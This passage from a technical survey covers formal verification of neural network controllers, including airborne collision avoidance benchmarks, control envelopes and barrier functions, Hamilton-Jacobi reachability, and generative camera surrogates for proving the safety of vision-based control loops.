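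Argmax creates a guard wherever the two highest scores are equal. To prove that a set of states can produce only one advisory, a tool has to show that that advisory's score exceeds each of the other eight throughout the set. The network then adds no uncertainty, because every state receives the same advisory. If the proof fails, the tool has to follow every advisory that could have the highest score, and each of these branches uses a different network at the next step.

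The pilot's response adds further branches. With g = 32.2 feet per second squared, the benchmark allows these accelerations:

| Advisory | Accelerations the pilot may choose |
|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | −g/8, 0 or g/8 |
| Do not climb; descend | −g/3, −7g/24 or −g/4 |
| Do not descend; climb | g/4, 7g/24 or g/3 |
| Strengthen descent (two target rates) | −g/3 |
| Strengthen climb (two target rates) | g/3 |

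An advisory other than "clear of conflict" requires no acceleration if it repeats the previous one and the aircraft already complies. Even if only one advisory is possible at each step, the pilot's three choices per second allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences of accelerations in the benchmark's ten seconds. The organisers therefore let tools assume that the pilot either always chooses the middle acceleration or always chooses the "worst" one, which brings the aircraft closest to the intruder.

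CORA and JuliaReach do not support several controllers in discrete time, so their developers wrote custom algorithms for this benchmark. CROWN-Reach bounded the scores at each step and checked that the advisory was unique. All three tools analysed the four initial climb rates separately. JuliaReach was run with only the middle acceleration, and no results were reported for immrax. Where tools analysed the same case, their results agreed, and no case took more than 0.4 seconds.

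| Initial climb rate (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | Verified | Verified |
| −22.5 | Verified | Falsified |
| −25.5 | Falsified | Falsified |
| −28.5 | Falsified | Falsified |

The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the requirement is that the vertical distance stays above 100 feet at each of the ten steps. If the pilot accelerates at a, one second changes the state to

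h⁺ = h − v − a/2 and v⁺ = v + a.

The strongest upward acceleration under any advisory is g/3, about 10.7. Applying it for two seconds gives h = h₀ − 2v₀ − 21.5. For v₀ = −25.5 and h₀ = −129, this is −99.5, which is too close. For v₀ = −28.5, every starting altitude leads to a violation. No advisory could have prevented these violations, so we cannot judge the networks' quality from the falsified verdicts in the last two rows.

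The benchmark also checks only altitude, while a near mid-air collision requires the aircraft to be within 500 feet horizontally as well. τ starts at 25 seconds, and the test ends when the aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting. A violation is therefore less serious than a near mid-air collision, and a "verified" verdict doesn't cover the most dangerous part of the encounter.

The full benchmark requires safety for every choice the pilot can make. A single unsafe sequence of choices violates this requirement, so the falsified cases show that the last three climb rates fail it. The result for −19.5 remains open, because the two strategies cover only two of the possible sequences. Choosing the worst acceleration at each step may not give the worst outcome overall, although it would if the advisories were always the same. A pilot who climbs slightly faster reaches a different state, in which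 the network may issue a different advisory.

One way to close this gap is to treat the acceleration as an interval, such as [g/4, g/3] for "climb". A single set then covers all three choices, but its range of climb rates widens by 2.7 feet per second every second, and a wider set is more likely to straddle the boundary between two advisories. The other way is to follow every sequence separately. CORA took 0.12 seconds for the worst-case strategy at −19.5, so 59,049 such runs would take about two hours if the advisory stays unique in all of them.

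## Proving safety with no time limit

The VerticalCAS analyses cover only ten seconds, and a longer flowpipe would extend that limit without removing it. A proof with no time limit relies on an invariant set, which the system never leaves once it is inside. If such a set contains every starting state and no unsafe state, the system is safe forever.

Sometimes a single control step is enough to prove safety for all time. With the command u = −0.5·ReLU(x), the vehicle moves from offsets in [−1, 1] to offsets in [−1, 0.5]. The zonotope bound for this step was [−1, 0.75], which also lies inside [−1, 1]. Every later step therefore starts in [−1, 1], and the vehicle never leaves that range. Separate intervals gave [−1.5, 1], which extends beyond [−1, 1], so they cannot support this argument.

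For most plants, the set of safe states is not invariant. A car 5 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has not crashed yet, but it will if its brakes can slow it by only 5 metres per second each second. An invariant subset has to leave out such states, and finding one is the main difficulty.

### A control envelope and its proof

Let p be the gap between two cars, w the speed at which it is closing, and a the following car's acceleration. If the front car keeps a constant speed, then dp/dt = −w and dw/dt = a. Braking at the maximum rate B stops the gap from closing after it has shrunk by w²/(2B), so the invariant set is

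p > w²/(2B) when w is positive, and p > 0 otherwise.

A controller that holds its command for T seconds must leave enough room to brake afterwards. If the gap is still closing at the end of the period, this means

p − wT − aT²/2 > (w + aT)²/(2B).

With B = 5, T = 0.1 and w = 10, a car 12 metres behind may accelerate at up to about 4.7. At 11 metres it must brake slightly, and at 10.5 metres it must brake at about 2.5 or more. A rule like this, which permits a range of safe commands in each state, is called a control envelope.

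Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for proving such rules safe. Its programs can assign values, choose freely between options, test conditions, follow differential equations and repeat. The formula [α]ψ means that ψ holds after every run of the program α. For the two cars, α is a loop that picks any command the envelope allows and then lets the cars move for at most T seconds. The loop may repeat any number of times, so a proof covers trips of any length.

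Engineers prove such formulas with KeYmaera X, an interactive theorem prover. The proof shows that the invariant holds at the start, that one pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies p > 0. The proof does not need a formula for the plant's motion, so the method also works for differential equations with no closed-form solution.

### From the envelope to the network

Proving facts about thousands of network weights is far beyond what KeYmaera X was designed for. VerSAILLE, the method that Teuber and colleagues introduced, keeps the network out of that proof. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that relates each state to its permitted commands. The network then has to satisfy one property:

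for every state in the invariant set, the network's command satisfies the formula.

If the control envelope permits every action the network takes within the invariant set, the envelope's safety proof also covers the network. This condition concerns a single execution of the network and contains no differential equations. The network's behavior outside the invariant set doesn't affect safety, because the system never reaches those states.

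Closed-loop tools that use flowpipes have difficulty proving the same result. Near the edge of the invariant set, only almost full braking keeps the car inside, and even a small over-approximation of its motion crosses the edge. Teuber and colleagues found that these tools therefore could not guarantee safety for unlimited time over the whole set.

### Checking polynomial requirements

The braking condition contains the square of the network's output, while many network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Mosaic adapts a linear verifier to polynomial requirements on piecewise-linear networks:

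1. Enclose each polynomial constraint between piecewise-linear bounds, using OVERT's method.
2. Divide the network's inputs into regions, and collect all the unsafe outputs for each region into one linear query.
3. Run the linear verifier on each query. Each counterexample it finds belongs to a region where the network is a single linear function.
4. Replace the network by that linear function and use an exact solver to check whether the region violates the original polynomial requirement.

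The second step avoids analysing the same inputs repeatedly. For the collision-avoidance networks below, a simple rewriting could produce up to 39 trillion queries, compared with 19,000 for Mosaic. The fourth step removes false alarms caused by the linear bounds, so Mosaic always gives the correct answer if it has enough time. In the worst case, its running time is exponential in the number of neurons and doubly exponential in the number of inputs. If the exact solver were given the whole network, the running time would be doubly exponential in the number of neurons as well.

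Teuber and colleagues implemented Mosaic for ReLU networks in a tool called N3V. For cruise control, N3V took 47 to 300 seconds, depending on the network's size and the linear bounds, to either prove the network safe or list all its counterexample regions. They also trained a network to steer a Zeppelin in changing wind. It performed very well on average but was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because it could fail in unlikely gusts.

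The main test used vertical collision-avoidance networks larger than those in the competition, with six hidden layers of 45 ReLUs each. The intruder flies level, at any relative height up to 8,000 feet, and the aircraft meet in 6 to 40 seconds. The envelope came from Jeannin and colleagues' earlier proof about airborne collision avoidance.

| Previous advisory | Result | Hours | Counterexample regions |
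|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0.35 | 0 |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0.28 | 0 |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | Unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 |
| Climb at 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 |
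| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | Unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 |

Finding the first counterexample took between 2 and 83 minutes, and most of the remaining time went into finding all the others. In one counterexample, the aircraft has been told to climb, the network reverses the advisory to a strong descent, and a near mid-air collision follows six seconds later. A complete list of unsafe regions is useful for retraining the network or deciding where a backup controller should take over.

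The two safe results do not show that the whole system is safe. Each of these two networks can issue an advisory that switches the system to one of the six unsafe networks for the next decision. The analysis also ignores "clear of conflict" advisories. A partial search with climbing or descending intruders found counterexamples for the two safe networks too. For "do not climb", the linear bounds alone produced false counterexamples, so the proof depended on Mosaic's exact check.

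### Sigmoid and max-pooling networks

VerSAILLE itself works for sigmoid networks. Its theory covers piecewise-Noetherian activations, a class that includes functions whose derivatives are polynomials in the functions themselves. Teuber and colleagues point out that sigmoid qualifies because σ′ = σ(1 − σ). The envelope's proof therefore applies to any sigmoid network that satisfies the derived property.

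Mosaic cannot check that property, because a sigmoid network has no regions where it is exactly linear. A verifier that combines bounds on sigmoid with branch and bound could try instead, but it would probably return "unknown" wherever the network's command lies exactly on the limit the envelope allows. Max-pooling is piecewise linear, so it fits Mosaic's theory, but N3V supports only ReLU.

The standard input format for network verifiers used to be another obstacle. Ladner and colleagues report that its second version, released in 2026, can express nonlinear operations and properties involving several networks. Tools in the 2026 competition could read most benchmarks in the new format, but a tool that can read a nonlinear requirement may not be able to prove it.

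### Barrier functions with kinks

For many plants, nobody has published a suitable envelope. Engineers can instead train a second network, b, to describe the invariant set as the states where b(x) ≥ 0. If b is smooth, the set is invariant when

∇b(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α·b(x)

for some α > 0. The left side is the rate at which b changes. Deep inside the set b may fall, but at the edge, where b = 0, it may not. A function that meets this condition is called a barrier function. For a control barrier function, it is enough that some available command u satisfies the condition in each state.

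The kinks of a ReLU network, where this gradient does not exist, make up a negligible share of the states, so it's tempting to check the condition everywhere else. Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, show why this fails. Their plant has two state variables:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + u and dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂.

Four ReLUs can compute the barrier b = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, and the proposed invariant set, where b ≥ 0, is a diamond. Wherever b has a gradient, its slope in x₁ is 1 or −1, so with no limit on u, some command can always stop b from falling.

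At the top corner, however, x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, so x₂ grows at rate 5 whatever the command. To keep b from falling, states just to the left or right of the corner must move toward x₁ = 0. At the corner itself, moving left or right takes the state out of the diamond. Every run that starts in the part of the diamond where x₂ > 0.2 also eventually leaves, because x₂ keeps growing there.

Zhang and colleagues replace the gradient condition with one that treats each linear piece of b separately. At every state on the edge of the set, some command must meet two requirements for at least one piece that touches the state:

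- b does not fall according to that piece's formula.
- The state does not move out of the region where that formula applies.

Inside a region, only the first requirement applies. At the top corner, the right-hand piece requires dx₁/dt ≤ −5 to stop b from falling and dx₁/dt ≥ 0 to stay in the region. The left-hand piece requires dx₁/dt ≥ 5 and dx₁/dt ≤ 0. No command satisfies either pair, so the check correctly rejects the barrier. Zhang and colleagues prove that the set is invariant if and only if the new condition holds. *SEEV* (2024) uses the same conditions and calls violations where pieces meet "hinge" counterexamples.

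To check the condition, the algorithm divides the state space into boxes and uses linear bounds to find the boxes where b could be zero. It lists the linear pieces that reach the edge of the set and the places where those pieces meet, then searches each for a counterexample. A separate check confirms that the set contains no bad states.

| Plant | State variables | Hidden layers × width | Pieces on the edge | Time |
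|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial test system | 2 | 1 × 1,024 | 548 | 108 seconds |
| Polynomial test system | 2 | 2 × 512 | 1,150 | 620 seconds |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree trunk | 3 | 2 × 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 hours |
| Spacecraft rendezvous | 6 | 3 × 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 hours |
| High-order test system | 8 | 1 × 16 | 37 | 35 seconds |

These times come from a desktop computer in 2023. For the aircraft, listing the pieces took all but 18 seconds. The general solvers dReal and Z3 did not finish within three hours on most of the two-variable networks, or within six hours on any of the aircraft networks. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of state variables affects the running time most. The eight-variable case was quick only because its network was tiny.

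A verified control barrier function shows that a safe command exists, but not that a particular controller will issue it. In the tree-trunk problem, dReal rejected one of the verified barriers when it was paired with a fixed controller. It found a state where the controller made b fall at a rate of 1.3, although doing nothing would have been safe. The guarantee therefore applies to a system with a safety filter, which replaces each unsafe command with the nearest safe one.

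### Smooth certificates and discrete steps

Barriers built from sigmoid or tanh have no kinks, but the verifier has to bound the network's gradient as well as its output. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding the chain-rule calculation of the gradient to the network. α,β-CROWN then bounds the result like any other function, splitting the state space where the bounds are too loose.

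The same technique works for Lyapunov functions, which Lyapunov perception contracts also use. In continuous time, the condition is ∇V(x) · f(x, u) ≤ −κ·V(x) for some κ > 0. In practice, the check excludes a small neighbourhood of the target, because V and its rate of change both approach zero there and even slightly loose bounds would fail to prove the condition.

The discrete-time condition needs no derivative. If g(x) is the next state, it requires only

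V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x),

so V and the controller can both contain ReLUs. Take the vehicle whose network computes y = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(−x) and whose next offset is x − 0.5y. The next offset is 0 for positive x and 0.5x for negative x. With V(x) = |x|, the condition holds for κ = 0.5, and the kinks at zero do not matter.

α,β-CROWN checks conditions over boxes, whereas the invariant set usually has the form V(x) < ρ. Requiring V to fall throughout a surrounding box would often reject a valid V. Li and colleagues instead check, for every state in the box, that either V(x) ≥ ρ or V falls and the next state is still in the box.

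Their version for disturbances allows V to rise by up to v at each step:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)·V(x) + v.

The set V(x) ≤ ρ is then invariant if v/κ ≤ ρ and no step leaves the box. Suppose the vehicle's estimate is y = x + e, with |e| ≤ E. The next offset is 0.5x − 0.5e, so κ = 0.5 and v = 0.5E. The vehicle therefore stays within |x| ≤ 1 forever if E ≤ 1, which matches the largest uniform error bound found earlier from the perception contract.

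A discrete-time proof covers only the sampling instants, and the function g, which gives the state at the next instant, usually has no formula. A proof about the physical plant must therefore replace g with an enclosure of all the states the plant can reach throughout one control period, such as a short flowpipe.

Verifiers have become faster since 2023. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), α,β-CROWN's developers report that a new method cut the size and running time of neural Lyapunov problems by over 50%. α,β-CROWN can also process tens of thousands of pieces of the state space at once on a graphics processor, but the number of pieces still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

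*Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) still describes verification as the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions. Its method uses a bound H on the second derivatives, so in a box of radius r, a first-order Taylor expansion around the centre has an error of at most H·r²/2. The method needs a smooth network, so it excludes ReLU.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

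Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the safe set directly, so nobody has to propose one. It starts from a function l(x) that is positive in safe states and zero or negative in bad ones. For an aircraft on a runway 20 metres wide, l could be 10 − |x|, where x is the distance from the centre line. The value V(x, t) is the lowest value l reaches between time t and the end of the analysis under the worst possible disturbances. The system is safe from every state where V is positive.

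A solver stores V on a grid of states and works backwards from the end, where V = l. At each step it lets the disturbance push the state in the direction that lowers V fastest. V often has kinks, as l does on the centre line, and others appear where two different disturbances are equally dangerous. The theory handles these kinks with viscosity solutions, which need not be differentiable everywhere. The controller can also contain ReLUs, because the solver needs only the range of the controller's commands in each state.

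The standard method assumes the controller knows the true state x. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) instead fixes the controller and treats the perception error as the disturbance. The controller receives x + e, where e can be any error within given limits. If the controller has a simple formula, the worst error can be computed exactly. For a neural controller, α,β-CROWN bounds the commands separately at each grid point, which preserves most of the command's dependence on the state.

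The test case was a taxiing aircraft with three state variables and a simple controller. Solving the problem on a grid of 101 points per variable took at most 2 seconds for a 20-second horizon. The aircraft was safe from its starting state for error limits that covered up to 99.68% of the errors in a set of simulated test images. At 99.7% it was no longer safe, but other controller settings kept it safe. The proof leaves out the camera and the network and assumes no error ever exceeds the limits.

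The second system is a rover that navigates in the dark, so its position error grows until it turns on its headlights. Computing the neural controller's bounds took about 30 minutes, and solving for V took another 20 seconds. The bounds made the computed unsafe set larger than that of the original controller, which the network had learned to imitate. Random simulation of the original controller missed many unsafe states, even with 10,000 runs from each grid point.

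Lin and colleagues also compared their method with NNV on a rover controlled by a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. NNV's unsafe set was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a half-second horizon and 3.2 times as large for a 2.5-second horizon. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while their method took under half a minute on a graphics processor. A grid avoids the wrapping effect, but its solution is approximate, so a rigorous proof would also need a bound on the numerical error.

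None of these analyses goes beyond 20 seconds. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability can prove safety with no time limit if the solver runs until V stops changing, because the safe set is then the same for every longer horizon. This requires error limits that do not grow with time, but the rover's error limits grow in the dark.

The grid restricts the method to a few state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million grid points and six need a trillion, which takes about 4 terabytes for a single copy of V. A drone model with 12 variables would need 10²⁴ points. Lin and colleagues suggest learning V with a neural network to avoid the grid. The learned function would need to be verified, much like a neural barrier function.

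### What the user has to supply

All these methods need the plant's equations and a definition of the bad states. They differ in how much of the invariant set the user has to work out beforehand.

| Method | What else the user supplies | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| VerSAILLE and Mosaic | A control envelope, its invariant and a proof in KeYmaera X | The network breaks the envelope's rule, though the loop may still be safe |
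| Neural barrier or Lyapunov function | A trained candidate function, and a safety filter if the proof only shows that safe commands exist | The candidate may be wrong even if the system is safe |
| Hamilton-Jacobi reachability | Limits on the perception error and a grid | The starting state is unsafe under the worst error, or the command bounds or the grid are too coarse |

An envelope takes the most expertise, but one proof can cover every network trained for the same plant. A barrier function requires less theory, because a training program can generate candidates and use counterexamples to improve them. For a plant with three or four state variables, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is probably the easiest method to start with, and the set it computes can help find an invariant for a proof in KeYmaera X.

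## Bringing the camera into the proof

The Hamilton-Jacobi analysis of the taxiing aircraft replaced the camera and its network with limits on the perception error. A proof about the network's actual weights needs the map from the state and surroundings to the image, but no equation gives this map. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) point out in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that an image depends on the weather, the look of the car ahead and everything else on the road.

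Even with a perfect formula, the images would be hard to bound. Suppose a camera looks down at a white line, one pixel wide, on black tarmac. The image has eight rows, and the vehicle's position is uncertain by the width of one pixel. The line can lie in either of two columns or partly in both, at the same position in every row. If a tool stores a separate range for each pixel, the 16 pixels in those columns can vary independently from black to white. The resulting set includes images in which the line is broken, missing or twice as wide, and the network's outputs on those images widen the bounds on the command.

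Researchers therefore replace the camera with a camera surrogate, a function from state to image that a verifier can analyse. They derive some surrogates from geometry and train others on images.

### Cameras built from geometry

In a pinhole camera with focal length f, a point at sideways distance X, height Y and distance Z in front of the lens appears in the image at (fX/Z, fY/Z). Mitra and colleagues describe two methods that build on such models. NNLander-VeriF, a tool for aircraft landing, represents the camera and the runway as a neural network and joins it to the controller, so that a network verifier can analyse both together. A different runway requires a new camera network.

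The other method models the surroundings as a collection of triangles and divides the vehicle's positions into regions within which the camera takes exactly the same picture, so the verifier has to run the network only once per region. But the number of regions can be almost as large as the number of possible images, and the largest scenes, with up to 800 triangle edges, took about an hour. A later version that handles sets of images together scales much better.

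Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, cut the scene into objects that move separately. In Acrobot, a pendulum with two arms, the first arm turns about a fixed point and the second turns about the end of the first. Each arm has a mask α, which is 1 on the arm's pixels and 0 elsewhere, with values in between at the edges. With one object in front of a background, a pixel has the value

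(1 − α)·background + α·object.

Suppose the background is 0.2, the arm is 0.9, and α varies between 0.3 and 0.6 as the arm turns. The pixel then equals 0.9α + 0.2(1 − α), which simplifies to 0.2 + 0.7α and lies between 0.41 and 0.62. Bounding 0.9α and 0.2(1 − α) separately would give 0.35 to 0.68. Estornell and colleagues avoid much of this loss of precision by using an existing tool, DeepG, to bound each mask and object by linear functions of the arm's angle. CROWN then combines these functions into bounds on the whole image.

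Estornell and colleagues tested controllers with six fully connected layers on colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At that size, bounding the images for one step took 4 seconds for a simple pendulum, 17 for CartPole (a cart balancing a pole) and 26 for Acrobot. The reachable sets remained useful for several steps but tended to be looser for larger images. They may widen partly because the last stage combines the range of commands with the range of states and discards the relationship between them. The bounds are sound for scenes that consist of flat, movable pieces, as in these simulators. The researchers acknowledge that real scenes would need a further guarantee.

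Neural radiance fields, which learn a three-dimensional scene from photographs, can render more realistic views. Mitra and colleagues mention a safety filter that uses one to predict the next camera image. Its developers left bounds on the rendering error to future work.

### Conditional generative networks

A conditional generative adversarial network, or conditional GAN, uses a generator network that learns to produce an image for a given state. During training, a second network learns to distinguish the generated images from real ones, and the generator learns to make this harder. The generator also takes a few random numbers, called latent variables, to account for differences between images taken in the same state.

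Sydney Katz and colleagues introduced this kind of surrogate for an aircraft on a taxiway in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). They joined the generator to the controller to form a single network with four inputs: the aircraft's offset, its heading error and two latent variables. The 8 × 16 grey image becomes a hidden layer with 128 values, and existing closed-loop tools can analyse the combined network.

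Their method divides the states into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, it bounds the steering command, combines that range with the range of states, and marks as reachable every cell the result touches. Cai and colleagues identify two sources of error: combining the ranges loses the link between state and command, and rounding up to whole cells adds unreachable states at every step.

To keep the link, Cai and colleagues composed the plant with the generator and controller. They first added the plant's equations to the network as an extra layer, but α,β-CROWN failed because its early, loose bounds on the steering angle extended past 90 degrees, where the tangent in the steering equation is infinite. They succeeded with exact star sets followed by a linear approximation of the plant with a proven error bound. To reduce the rounding, they also unrolled the loop, joining several control periods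 into one large network and rounding only at the end.

| | Original method | Composed | Composed, two steps unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one cell after two steps | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells in the final set | 661 | 383 | 240 |

In all three analyses the computed set shrank towards the centre line and stopped changing after 22 to 26 seconds. The final set is therefore invariant, and the result for the surrogate loop holds for all time.

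Emergency braking was much harder. The state consists of the car's speed and its distance to a stationary car ahead, and the controller acts 20 times per second. Cai and colleagues divided the state space into 10,000 cells, each 0.6 metres by 0.3 metres per second. A car in the slowest row moves at most 15 millimetres per step, but rounding up can advance the computed set by a whole cell. When they analysed one step at a time, the set eventually reached the obstacle, so they could not prove any cell safe, even for a nearly stationary car 60 metres from it.

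Unrolling two steps proved 384 cells safe, and unrolling three proved 2,669. Simulation found collisions from 3,463 others, which left 3,868 undecided. Running the controller at 5 instead of 20 steps per second reduced the undecided share from 38.7% to 3.5%, because fewer steps mean less rounding. It also made the braking slightly worse, so the system was easier to verify but less safe.

### A generator driven by the state alone

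In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the looseness to the latent variables. These have no physical meaning, so a verifier has to allow a wide range of values, and the generator can then produce images the camera never would. Their own generator has no latent variables. It turns two state variables into a 96 × 96 greyscale image through three fully connected layers and three layers that each double the resolution.

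Training minimises L_rec + λ·L_ctrl. The first term, L_rec, is the squared pixel error, with each pixel weighted by its influence on the controller. To measure this influence, Geng and colleagues cover a small patch of an image and record how much the controller's command changes, then repeat this across the image. A pixel's influence is the average change over all patches that contain it. An error on the car ahead should therefore count for more than an error in the sky.

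The second loss compares the controller's commands for the generated image Î and the camera image I:

L_ctrl = ‖C(Î) − C(I)‖².

The second loss made the largest difference on Mountain Car. Without it, the average command error was 0.248, and runs with the generator deviated from runs with the simulator's camera by 3.05% of the state range. With it, at a weight λ of 0.1, these figures fell to 0.018 and 0.07%. Raising λ to 100 barely improved the commands but made the image error 2.8 to 10.8 times as large as without the second loss. At that setting, the generator fits the controller's responses more than the camera's images. Even at 0.1, the training depends on one particular controller, so the generator needs at least to be checked again for a new controller.

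To verify the loop, Geng and colleagues start from a box of states and use linear bound propagation through the generator and controller to bound the command. They then apply the plant's equations to the ranges of state and command to get the next box. This again drops the link between state and command that Cai and colleagues preserved. Still, the generator and controller caused most of the excess width, 67% to 78% on average across the four test systems. Their share was smaller for narrow boxes and reached 83% to 96% for the widest.

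Geng and colleagues chose a fast form of linear bounds because covering a whole starting set takes thousands of boxes. The fast form took about one to two seconds per box. For the braking system, full backward CROWN gave intervals about a third as wide but took 98 seconds.

### Choosing where to split

A box may be undecided because it contains both safe and unsafe starting states, in which case no bound can classify the whole box, or because the bounds are too loose even though its states are all safe or all unsafe. Geng and colleagues treat these cases differently. They first simulate 1,000 runs and fit a statistical model that predicts robustness, a number that is negative exactly when a run breaks the requirement. If the predicted robustness changes sign inside a box, the algorithm cuts the box across the predicted boundary.

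Otherwise it looks for the state variable that most affects the commands:

1. Halve the box along one variable.
2. Simulate a run from the centre of each half.
3. Add up the differences between the two runs' commands over all 20 steps.
4. Repeat for the other variables, and cut along the one with the largest total.

In CartPole, the requirement hardly depends on the cart's velocity, and a single image does not show the velocity. But velocity affects later images by changing the cart's position. The action-guided rule made 34% of its cuts on velocity. A rule based only on predicted robustness made 6% of its cuts on velocity and left 63% of the starting set undecided. Poor predictions can waste time but can't produce a false certificate, because every verdict comes from the verifier.

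The table compares the average width of the two surrogates' robustness intervals over ten small boxes. It also gives the share of the whole starting set still undecided after 400 seconds of computing, or 800 for CartPole and braking, whose starting sets have four dimensions.

| Benchmark | Requirement over 20 steps | Width, conditional GAN | Width, state only | Undecided, halving every variable | Undecided, action-guided |
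|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | The pole tilts by at most 12° | 0.963 | 0.014 | 21.88% | 8.18% |
| Mountain Car | The car reaches the hilltop | 0.322 | 0.173 | 1.01% | 1.01% |
| Pendulum | The angle falls to 0.15 or less | 1.533 | 0.793 | 20.44% | 4.31% |
| Braking | The car avoids a collision and stops within 3.5 metres of the obstacle | 1.832 | 0.477 | 80.55% | 55.55% |

The state-only generator makes the intervals at least 1.9 times narrower on all four benchmarks. The factor reaches 69 on CartPole but is at most 3.8 on the other three. Part of the gain comes from a weaker claim, because the state-only generator allows only one image in each state, while the conditional GAN allows a range.

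The fall in the undecided share from 21.88% to 8.18% is also specific to CartPole. On Pendulum, the rule based on predicted robustness did as well as the action-guided one. A fairer baseline for CartPole is the simpler rule that always halves the widest variable, which left 17.94% undecided. "Decided" includes boxes that the verifier proved to break the requirement, so 8.18% undecided does not mean the rest is safe. The horizons are also short, with 20 steps covering 0.4 seconds for CartPole and 2 seconds for braking.

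### Adding lighting and weather

A generator with one image per state cannot represent a change in the light. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, therefore bring latent variables back but give each a physical meaning and a range. The state determines the shapes in the image. The latent variables z then adjust each channel h of the last hidden layer, and later of the image itself, to

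(1 + γ(z))·h + β(z),

where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. The verifier only needs a standard relaxation for the product γ(z)·h, since the other layers are of familiar types. The training images come from simulated runs in which the controller acts on the true state, but Akinwande and colleagues fit the generator to the images alone and do not tune it to the controller. In the training runs the conditions stayed fixed from start to finish, but the proof lets them change at every step. It therefore also covers light that flickers 20 times per second, which is sound but makes the requirement harder to prove.

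Akinwande and colleagues first searched each of the 10,000 braking cells for a collision by simulation. For the rest, they computed forward bounds, split the boxes, and unrolled the loop where that was not enough. Finally, they worked backwards from the collision states to show that the forward sets could not lead to them. With Cai and colleagues' grey conditional GAN, the method decided every cell: 6,536 were safe and 3,464 were not. The backward step settled 3,774 of the safe cells, and unrolling settled only three.

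Many of the unsafe cells are weak evidence about the network, because no controller could prevent a collision from them. Full braking slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so it needs about v²/15.86 metres to stop from speed v. Roughly 32% of the starting states in the grid are closer than that.

For colour images, using the new generator, the procedure had decided 8,175 cells when Akinwande and colleagues reported their results, and had proved 4,677 of them safe. Nearly all the undecided cells were still waiting for analysis. This result depended on replacing the benchmark's perception network, which uses attention layers, with a small convolutional one. In equal computing time, the procedure verified 120 cells with the convolutional network and 10 with the original-size attention network. But the attention network was more accurate, with an average distance error of 0.17 metres compared with 0.38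 metres for the convolutional network.

### Sampling the starting states

Covering every starting state takes too many boxes, so Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, draw starting states at random and verify each for K steps against every value of the latent variables. Each proof is easier because it starts from a single point, with initial uncertainty only in the image. The guarantee is probabilistic over starting states and worst-case over the images. With their 2,000 samples, Hoeffding's inequality gives 95% confidence that the probability of a new starting state being safe is at least the share of samples proved safe, minus 0.03. If all 2,000 proofs succeeded, this bound would be quite pessimistic, at about 97% compared with 99.85% from an exact binomial calculation. As with conformal prediction,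 the probability is an average and may not hold in every part of the starting set.

Ma and colleagues also trained the controllers to be verifiable, by penalising wide bounds on the vehicle's distance from the centre line. They tested the controllers on a simulated aircraft, a simulated car and a one-tenth-scale car in a model city. In all three, the guaranteed probability of safety was well above that of the controllers they compared them with.

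### The studies side by side

A dash marks a missing figure. The run time for Geng and colleagues is a limit they set in advance.

| Study | Image | Activations | Pooling | Horizon | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estornell and colleagues | Up to 100 × 100, colour | — | None | Several steps | 4 to 26 seconds per step at full size, for the image bounds alone |
| Cai and colleagues, taxiing | 8 × 16, grey | ReLU | None | Until the set stopped changing | — |
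| Cai and colleagues, braking | 32 × 32, grey | ReLU and others | — | Up to 3 steps unrolled at a time | 374 GPU-hours |
| Geng and colleagues | 96 × 96, grey | ReLU, with sigmoid, tanh or a clamp at the outputs | None | 20 steps | 400 or 800 seconds per benchmark |
| Akinwande and colleagues, Cai's generator | 32 × 32, grey | ReLU and others | — | 238 steps (11.9 seconds) | 1,043 GPU-hours |
| Akinwande and colleagues, new generator | 32 × 32, colour | ReLU, tanh | None in the generator | 238 steps (11.9 seconds) | 550 GPU-hours for 82% of the cells |
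| Ma and colleagues | 8 × 16, grey | — | None | K steps | — |

The taxiing row also describes the system that Sydney Katz and colleagues used. Where the layers are known, none is a max-pooling layer.

### From the surrogate to the real camera

Every certificate obtained with a learned surrogate for the camera applies to the control loop containing that surrogate, as Cai, Geng, Akinwande and their colleagues all say. They and others offer several reasons to expect the result to hold for the loop with the real camera.

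One assumption is that the generated images look right. On colour braking images, Akinwande and colleagues' generator scored 0.823 out of a maximum of 1 for structural similarity, compared with 0.489 for the earlier conditional GAN. But this score is an average over held-out frames from a simulator, and a rare glare that blinds the network could cause a crash even though it would barely change the average.

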